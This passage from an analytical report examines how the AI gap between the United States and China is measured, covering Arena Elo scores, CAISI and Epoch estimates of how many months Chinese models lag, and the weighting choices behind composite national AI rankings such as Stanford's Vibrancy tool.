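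### Thirty-nine points on Arena

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, where people vote on models' answers to their questions. Arena turns the votes into scores with a method like the Elo system for rating chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest American score, 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had the highest Chinese score, 1,464.

An Elo score is meaningful only in comparison with another, because the difference between the two predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. The odds are 10 raised to the power of that difference divided by 400. Here the difference is 39 points, so the odds are 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 wins about 56 of every 100 votes.

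Stanford HAI got 2.7 percent by dividing a 39-point gap by a score of 1,464, which makes sense only on a scale with a real zero. Arena's zero is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, people would still prefer Claude 56 percent of the time, but the gap would be 39 divided by 2,464, or 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4 percent.

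Even the choice of divisor changes the percentage slightly. Stanford HAI gives the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one as 3.4 percent in one place and 3.3 percent in another, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by the lower score and then by the higher.

The Next Web wrote that the gap between the two countries had "collapsed" to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences on standard benchmarks, so they are not on the same scale as the 2.7 percent. The American lead has narrowed on Arena too, but not by as much as the comparison suggests.

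Claude's 56 percent share of the votes is hard to interpret because many of the voters' questions may be easy. If both models answer half of the questions so well that voters choose at random, Claude must win 62 percent of the votes on the other half to reach 56 percent overall. If four fifths of the questions are that easy, Claude must win 80 percent of the votes on the rest. The Arena score is the same in both cases, but Claude's lead on the harder questions is much larger in the second.

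Stanford HAI concedes that a model's Arena rank may also partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It cites a 2025 analysis which argued that developers could privately test several versions of a model, and which found that training on Arena-style conversations improves performance on tests derived from Arena.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested 35 models on 16 benchmarks made up of tasks with checkable answers, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A plain average of the results would treat easy and hard questions alike, so CAISI used a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as it would for students and exam questions.

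In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73 percent chance when its ability is one unit higher. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

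CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5, times DeepSeek's.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
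|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 112.5 | 99% |

In July CAISI said that every 400 points on the scale represents a tenfold increase in the odds. That makes the ratio about 14 instead of 12.5 and raises the last column by at most three percentage points.

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores is 48 percentage points on hard tasks and 9 on easy ones. A developer that wants to look close to the leader can therefore do so by reporting accurate results from easy tests.

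CAISI converted the gap from points to months by finding the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a straight line through each country's successive best models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### Near-ties and wide gaps

CAISI's results for single benchmarks, shown here as the percentage of tasks solved, fall into two groups.

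| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | 33 |
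| PortBench | Software | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 | 39 |

Both models solve nearly every problem on the mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. Researchers call such tests saturated. On the last three tests, the American model has a wide lead.

One reason may be secrecy. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used with only a few organisations. Developers can't easily train their models on these tasks, whereas they can train on public tests, either on purpose or because copies are all over the web. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond, the test with the widest gap, is public.

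The kind of work may also explain the difference. Hacking puzzles and software projects require a long series of correct steps, whereas an exam question requires only one answer. CAISI (2025) had already found this pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

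In DeepSeek's own published benchmark results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The model's estimated lag was therefore about two months or eight months, depending on who chose the tests.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

One commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* wrote that the result could mean either that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests or that the US government found that American models do best on tests only it can run. The commenter added that evaluators can tilt a comparison by overlooking faults in how they run some models, and that a Chinese evaluator might well reach the opposite conclusion.

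The point about tests that only the government can run applies to PortBench, but not to the other two tests with wide gaps. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI picked tests after seeing the scores or ran the model badly, but they don't show that it chose the right tests.

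The weights also matter. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in its results, so that one set of puzzles counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

When CAISI examined another Chinese model two months later, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used 15 benchmarks and left out abstract reasoning. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from the change of tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, where it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older.

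A deeper objection is that CAISI's formula puts all tasks on a single scale. It assumes that they differ only in difficulty, so a model that solves hard mathematics problems should also solve hacking puzzles of the same difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro does not fit that assumption well. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, yet its overall score was 199 points lower. CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. But the overall score still averages different abilities, so a customer who needs only one of them may see a different gap.

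Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August about press reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that officials had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments of models. If those reports are right, the published evaluations may not be a fair sample of what CAISI found.

### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI, which has no government role, also uses item response theory. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, estimating each one's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

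Part of that range comes from the timing of model releases. Alibaba's best model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on the index, Moonshot's of November 145.1 and DeepSeek's of December 144.6. Over the same months the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese model beats the previous Chinese best, and then it shrinks suddenly. Anyone who measures on the day of a big Chinese release will find a short lag. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects chip controls to stretch its release interval to a year, which would make the swings wider.

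Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding. Stanford HAI names DeepSeek-R1 as the model that matched the leader in February 2025, but in its own figures R1 was five Arena points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap at which R1 would win about 49 of every 100 votes against o1.

Epoch's staff also compare open-weight models with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the lag had grown by about a month since October 2025. Commentators often use the four-month figure for the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But the two gaps are not the same, since the top Chinese model in Stanford HAI's Arena comparison was not the top open-weight one.

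Edwards and Emberson put the same gap at 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes seven months. The lag was only four months because the leaders had gained those 8 points faster than usual.

### Looking back and looking forward

A gap in months can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. Suppose the leader scores 100 and gains 2 points a month, while the follower scores 90 and gains 1 point a month. The leader scored 90 five months ago, so the backward-looking gap is five months. The follower will need ten months to reach 100, so the forward-looking gap is ten months. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same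 pace.

CAISI and Epoch report backward-looking gaps, which need no forecast. A government needs the forward-looking gap to know how long it has before a rival acquires some ability.

Estimates of the gap can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates both kinds of gap. Two of the calculations use Artificial Analysis's index, and the others use Epoch's.

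| Kind of gap for Kimi K3 | Index | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 |
| Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | Epoch | 5.3 |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | Epoch | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, if Moonshot keeps its pace | Epoch | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking, if Z.ai gets there first | Epoch | 8.8 |
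| Forward-looking, from the trend for all Chinese models | Epoch | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Epoch's index includes subjects in which K3 was weaker, such as advanced mathematics. Epoch had tested K3 on only a few benchmarks by then, so scaling01 estimated its score from those and from results Moonshot had published.

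The forward-looking figures, which forecast when a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also depend on an estimated score. Mythos Preview had no Epoch score, so scaling01 inferred one of 161. The months are counted from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 came out 100 days later, which left about five months until the forecast match in late December. The forecast for Moonshot has a 90 percent interval from early November 2026 to late February 2027.

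CAISI has not estimated K3's overall lag in months. Its joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covered only cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models averaged 20 successes.

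In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which means it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The simulated network had no human defenders.

The British institute had also estimated how far open-weight models trail in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not K3.

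### Why some gaps must close

The two indexes that scaling01 used lead to opposite forecasts. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never catch up on Epoch's. One important difference is that the Artificial Analysis score cannot exceed 100, while Epoch's has no upper limit.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from a July workshop, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. Effective compute includes gains from better chips and algorithms, so it grows even for a developer whose budget stays the same. Each developer has a score, which can be any measure that never falls as effective compute rises. The paper proves that if the score has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers' scores shrinks to zero in the long run,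 even though the ratio of their effective compute grows without end.

A score that has a ceiling and never falls as compute grows must approach some highest value. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach that same value, but the slower developer's score takes longer to approach it.

Suppose the leader and the follower both start with 1 unit of effective compute, and each year the leader multiplies its compute by 10 and the follower by 3. Each gets an invented score of 100 × C / (C + 100), where C is its effective compute, so the score can approach 100 but never reach it.

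| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Leader's compute for each unit of the follower's | Years the follower is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 69.6 | 37 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 12.1 | 1,400 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 1.5 | 15,000 | 4.2 |

A journalist who looked at the scores in year 8 would report that the gap had effectively closed, although the follower had fallen from half a year behind to more than four years behind over the same period. The table also shows that the gap in points widens before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this happens for every score of this kind whose gap is not always zero.

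For scores without a ceiling, the result is usually the reverse, because the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. When compute rises from a million units to a trillion, that double logarithm (in base 10) rises only from 0.78 to 1.08.

That function marks the boundary because taking a logarithm once turns exponential growth into a straight line. The two developers' lines have different slopes, so they keep moving apart. Taking the logarithm again makes the difference settle at a constant value above zero. The gap closes for any smoothly growing score that rises more slowly than this function, and lasts for any that rises faster.

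Many abilities have both a measure with a ceiling and one without. A chess program's share of games won against people cannot exceed 100 percent, and a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so spending more on chess no longer improves that measure. The program's Elo rating against other programs can keep rising. Similarly, the share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes has a ceiling, while the length of the longest task it can manage does not. Success on one-hour tasks matters to an engineer who checks an assistant's work every hour, while task length matters to one who wants to leave it alone for a month.

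Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. Controls on chips can preserve a lasting gap if the capability that matters has no ceiling, but they only delay a rival if it has one. For some dangers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, what matters is whether a model passes a certain threshold, and slower developers will eventually pass it too.

The theorem has limits as a guide to the next few years, because it describes a long run that may be very far off and requires the follower's effective compute to keep growing. That growth may slow if leading companies keep their discoveries secret. Even a small gap matters in competition for rank, because a contract that goes to the best model goes to the leader. Researchers also replace tests once models approach the maximum score, so the gap on "the leading benchmarks" can reopen whenever a harder test comes into use.

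A ceiling also does not explain everything scaling01 found. It can make Chinese scores approach American ones but not overtake them. When scaling01 removed the ceiling's effect from the Artificial Analysis scores, the fastest Chinese developers still had a higher peak rate of progress than the American ones. Possible explanations include distillation, a focus on the skills the index rewards, and a lucky choice of period.

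### Models that outsiders cannot test

Backward-looking gaps usually run from a model's release date, but the company has the model earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from February would lengthen scaling01's central forward-looking gap for Moonshot from 8.6 months to about ten. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one estimate of the gap for an earlier Kimi model is less than two months if Mythos is left out and about six months if it is counted from February.

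CAISI obtained access to Mythos Preview for its July tests. On the Chrome tasks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Comparing GLM-5.2 with only the two widely available American models would have shown an American lead of about 20 points instead of 36.

Few outsiders get such access, and CAISI's headline comparison of the two countries in May covered only publicly released models. In scaling01's view, American developers were holding back their strongest systems, partly because of legal uncertainty over releasing models with dangerous skills. American safety testing may add a month between finishing a model and releasing it. Chinese developers may hold models back as well, though outsiders know little about this. No public index can detect unreleased models, so a regulation delaying American releases would shrink the measured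 gap without changing which models the laboratories have.

### Who quoted which number

The Stanford figure spread widely in both countries. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reported near parity between the countries' models, and Rogelberg told American readers of a shrinking gap in Arena scores. The United Nations University (UNU) repeated that the gap had closed and added that six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 Arena points of each other. Stanford HAI had said this of only four companies, all American, and the six were 79 points apart.

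Chinese state media cited the smaller estimates. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a gap of about 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record. The article also quoted Stanford's 2.7 percent and a dean at Tsinghua University who put the gap at two to three months. It left out CAISI's eight-month estimate but quoted Chinese experts on the country's weaknesses in reasoning, chips and original research.

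The two percentages in that article come from different series. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's figure for March was 2.7 percent. A reader who combined the two series would conclude that the gap more than tripled in the spring and then shrank.

American officials preferred the larger gap. Axios reported that before K3 appeared, policymakers and the heads of AI companies had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the joint test of K3 as evidence that the United States still led in frontier AI, although the test covered only hacking.

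Nationality does not fully predict the choice, because a small gap is also useful to Americans who want Washington to act. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* A CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI put the lag at three to 12 months. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of it, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), whose headline presented the report as a rare admission of defeat by American hawks.

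Forecasts changed in November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of Chinese chip technology and the American campaign against distillation.

On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that policymakers considering a slowdown need a different number, the size of the gap if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own compute, talent and data, and how much from American sources such as distillation and smuggled chips. Two Chinese developers could be the same number of months behind today, but one that learns mainly by copying would slow down when the Americans did, while one that relies on its own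 research would keep going.

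## Composite rankings of countries

A gap in months compares only the best models of two countries. Governments that want a single answer that also covers money, research, people and laws turn to composite indices, which combine many measures into one score for each country and rank countries by that score.

### From four measures to one score

The maker of an index first chooses the measures, called indicators. These come in different units, such as dollars and numbers of papers, so the maker converts them to a common scale, usually from 0 to 100. The maker then weights each indicator by its importance, and a country's score is the weighted average. The maker also decides whether to use national totals or divide them by population.

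A common way to rescale is the min-max formula:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The leading country scores 100 and the last scores 0. If the lowest value is close to zero, as it is for most counts of AI activity, a country's score is roughly its value as a percentage of the leader's. The table applies this method to four pairs of figures from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

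| Measure | United States | China | US score | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 100 | 4.3 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 41 | 100 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 16.3 | 100 |
| Index with weights of 25, 25, 25 and 25 percent | | | 64.3 | 66.1 |
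| Index with weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent | | | 71.5 | 59.3 |

China comes out ahead under the first set of weights and the United States under the second, and both sets are defensible. Jeffrey Ding chose equal weights because experts did not agree on how to weight the measures. Someone who knows how much subsidies inflate Chinese patent counts, and how poorly papers track the best models, could reasonably give patents and papers slightly less weight.

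The leading country can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose the maker scores each country by its share of the two countries' combined total, so that the United States gets 95.8 for investment and China gets 4.2. With equal weights, the United States then leads by 50.4 to 49.6. This method shrinks narrow gaps more than wide ones, which helps the United States because its lead in investment is the widest gap.

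Some makers of rankings use logarithms, so that each doubling counts the same. The United States then leads by 4.5 doublings in investment and 0.7 in models, while China leads by 2.6 in patents and 1.3 in publications. Adding these leads puts the United States ahead again, by 5.2 doublings to 3.9.

Comparisons between countries also depend on whether they adjust for population. China publishes about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States but has about four times as many people, so Americans publish more per person. China leads in patents by about six to one, so it still leads per person.

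### Stanford's index

The best-known composite comes from the Stanford team that produces the AI Index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranks 36 countries by 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. It rescales the indicators with the min-max formula. Four senior members of the team each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their weights.

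Education and responsible AI received low weights because the data covered too few countries, although both were considered important. The weights therefore reflect how much data was available as well as how important each subject was.

An indicator's weight in the index is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the index. Private investment makes up 15.9 percent of the economy pillar, which makes up 22.9 percent of the index, so its weight is about 3.6 percent. Some other indicators have odd weights when calculated this way.

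| Indicator | Weight in the whole index |
|---|---|
| Whether the government has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Number of AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Internet download speed | 3.7% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |

A country gains more from publishing a strategy, which is scored yes or no, than from leading the world in private investment. Such odd results arise because each pillar's weight is divided among its indicators, and policy has only three while research has eleven that count.

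A country with no data for an indicator receives the median value of the countries that have data, which helps weak countries and hurts strong ones. Several indicators come from LinkedIn data that covered only 69 percent of the countries in 2023.

For 2023 the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. Fattorini and colleagues' scores for earlier years show China ahead in 2017 and the United States overtaking it in 2018, just as Kai-Fu Lee and others were predicting that China would take the lead.

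*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), released in November, presents a revised version of the tool with data for 2024. AI Spectrum India reports that the revision reduced the scored indicators from 42 to 23, in seven pillars. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* (2025).

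China's score was lower than in the previous release, but the two scores are based on different indicators, so the drop does not show that China did worse. Stanford HAI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026. Until then, its latest ranking reflects conditions before DeepSeek released R1.

### Tortoise, ITIF and a Chinese index

Tortoise Media, a British news company, published its first Global AI Index in December 2019, covering 54 countries. According to SecurityInformed (2024), the fifth edition in September 2024 covered 83 countries and combined scale (a country's total capacity) with intensity (capacity relative to its population and economy). lovemoney's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked* reports that the index uses 122 indicators. Tortoise sorts them under three headings (implementation, innovation and investment) and divides these into seven smaller groups, such as talent and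 government strategy.

In *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (2020), the index's creator explains that talent, research and investment received the largest weights after consultation with expert advisers. The United States scored almost twice as high as China in the first edition, but Mousavizadeh said that experts expected China to overtake it in five to ten years, which would be between the end of 2024 and 2029. In the 2024 edition, the United States was still far ahead of China, with Singapore third.

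The Washington think tank ITIF compared only the United States, China and the European Union. EU Agenda's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a summary of ITIF's 2019 report, lists six categories: talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware. China led in adoption and data, and the United States led in the other four. ITIF gave the United States 44.2 out of 100 points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. The scores in its 2021 update were 44.6, 32.0 and 23.3.

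ITIF divided a fixed number of points among China, the European Union and the United States, so one could gain only if another lost. If all three had doubled their research, hiring and chip production, their scores would not have changed. The method suits a question about a race, but it cannot show whether anyone is making progress. ITIF also made data a separate category, which is unsurprising for 2019, when many people thought that data from China's phone users would decide the contest.

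A Chinese state research institute for scientific and technical information also compiles an index, with Peking University, from 41 indicators for 46 countries. It has ranked the United States first in all seven years. The institute released the 2026 ranking on 17 July, the same day Axios ran a headline saying that Kimi K3 had ended America's lead. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China.

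The Chinese index and Stanford's gave the United States nearly the same score in their latest editions, but they disagree about China.

| American lead over China, in points | Data for 2023 | Data for 2024 | Data for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state institute | 22.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Stanford, as first published | 29.9 | 41.7 | not yet published |

The Chinese institute finds that the lead is shrinking by about two points a year. In Stanford's index the lead grew, but the team changed the indicators between the two years, so its figures cannot show a trend. The two indices' points also differ in size because each index uses its own indicators and weights. The Chinese index, for example, includes international cooperation as one of its five main categories and counts patents per person.

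The institute's party secretary, Huang Qi, also said that China's leading models were 30.4 percent more efficient than American ones, measured as a model's score divided by the compute used to train it. This ratio favors smaller training runs, because scores rise much more slowly than compute. A model that scores 50 after using 100 units of compute has a ratio of 0.5, while one that scores 60 after using 300 units has a ratio of 0.2, although the second model is better.

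### What private investment leaves out

The United States has a larger lead in private investment than in any other common indicator, and that lead is growing. Fattorini and colleagues give the figures for 2023, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives those for 2024.

| Year | United States | China | Ratio | China's score if the leader gets 100 |
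|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23.1 | 4.3 |

Chinese companies received 60 percent more private investment in 2025 than in 2023, but China's rescaled score fell by more than half because the American total rose fourfold. On any index that gives the leader 100, a country's score can fall even if the country improves every year.

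Stanford's figure is the money investors put into AI start-ups. Its largest omission for China is state funding. Central and local governments there subsidize technology companies and invest in them through public funds, such as the national chip fund. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has no figures for government AI budgets.

To match American private investment in 2025, the Chinese state would have had to invest $273.5 billion, 22 times China's private investment. That is very unlikely for a single year, so leaving out state investment probably does not change which country is ahead, though it could greatly change the ratio. If the Chinese state invested twice as much as private investors, for instance, the American total would fall from 23 times China's to less than 8 times, before counting any American public money.

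Stanford's figure also omits what established companies spend from their own revenue, such as Alphabet's and Alibaba's spending on data centres. This hides more American spending than Chinese, because American companies spend far more. The two omissions therefore distort the comparison in opposite directions, by uncertain amounts. Prices also affect the comparison, because a dollar pays for more of an engineer's time where salaries are lower.

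The Chinese institute also uses venture capital as an indicator. One of its researchers, Li Xiuquan, said the gap between the two countries had widened on that measure.

### How far the rankings agree

All four indices rank the United States first and, among single countries, China second. This agreement is the most reliable result composites have produced, and it is stronger because a Chinese state institute produces one of the indices. But the makers use much of the same data and share many views about what counts, so the rankings are not independent.

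Those who build composite rankings disagree about how much the weights matter. Mousavizadeh called Tortoise's weights subjective, but said tests had shown that they affected the results much less than the countries' actual values did. Fattorini and colleagues write that their ranking depends heavily on the weights. Both can be right, because the gaps between countries' scores vary. When one country has nearly twice the score of the next, few reasonable weights will change the order, but further down the ranking, scores are so close that small changes in the weights do.

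In Stanford's ranking for 2023, only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. A national AI strategy was worth 4.4 points, so a country without one could have gained about half that difference by publishing one. In the 2024 scores that AIgazine lists, Singapore (16.43) and the United Arab Emirates (16.06) are both within 1.2 points of South Korea in fourth place.

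Stanford's 2024 release placed the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. India Weekly reports that the 2025 revision placed them sixth and seventh for the same year. Each country dropped three places only because Stanford changed its method and data.

The revision also affected news coverage. India's rise from seventh place to third made headlines, and AI Spectrum India credited the country's coordinated development of its AI industry. In the rankings as Stanford first published them, India rose only one place, from fourth to third. The larger rise is the fairer comparison because both positions come from the same method, but scores in that part of the table are so close that a gain of a few points may be enough to produce it.

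Prabhakar and colleagues avoid the problem in their comparison of AI policy in eight jurisdictions by keeping the categories separate. They do not combine estimates of national talent into one ranking because the sources define AI occupations differently. Without a single number, their comparison is harder to quote than an index.

### Small countries and national goals

Few governments can hope to pass the United States or China, so most compete for third place. A ranking can also give a small country a higher standing than it could ever reach on absolute totals.

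Singapore ranked tenth for 2023 in Stanford's index based on national totals, with 18.15 points. When Fattorini and colleagues divided the indicators by population, it rose to second with 43.72, ahead of the United States with 27.29. Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, came first. The ranking by totals also includes some measures already relative to size, such as the share of a country's LinkedIn members who work in AI. As a result, Luxembourg scored 26.25 on the index's economic competitiveness section, almost level with China's 27.09.

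The same countries rank high when measured by AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* reports that 60.9 percent of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, and that the share in the United Arab Emirates was more than three percentage points higher. The United States ranked 24th, at 28.3 percent. For a city state that buys its AI from abroad, these figures may matter more than the number of notable models it produces.

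South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and the choice of ranking affects whether it has succeeded. Stanford placed South Korea seventh for 2023 in its 2024 release and fourth for 2024 in the next one. In the later ranking, South Korea was 4.35 points behind third-placed India but only 0.6 ahead of the United Kingdom, so a slight change in the data could move it down more easily than up. Reaching third place would also be a modest achievement, since India's score was little more than a quarter of the American score.

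The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) became the subject of a diplomatic argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) has the transcript of the panel, which included IMF head Kristalina Georgieva and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Georgieva described the index and sorted countries into "those who make it happen, those who watch it happen" and those who wonder what is happening. She named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three, said that China was too big to rank that high, and counted India among the stronger emerging economies.

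The moderator, Ian Bremmer, then asked Vaishnaw about India's place in the "second grouping", and Vaishnaw replied that India belonged in the first. Kanchwala (2026), in *'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'*, quotes him as saying that he did not know the IMF's criteria, but that Stanford ranked India third in AI penetration and preparedness and second in talent. Many reports, including Storyboard18 (2026), presented this as a rebuttal of the IMF, although "second grouping" was Bremmer's phrase.

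Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* (2026) identifies Vaishnaw's source as the Vibrancy ranking. The ranking does not measure preparedness and hardly measures adoption. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. "Penetration" may refer to one of Stanford's LinkedIn indicators, which compares how often people in similar jobs in different countries list AI skills.

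Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the IMF's index as a measure of demand, meaning how ready a country is to use AI, and Stanford's as a measure of supply. The IMF's index covers infrastructure, workers' skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation. India has a very large number of engineers and AI projects, which raises its totals, but hundreds of millions of its people have poor access to the things the IMF counts. India can therefore rank third in Stanford's index and much lower in the IMF's without either being wrong.

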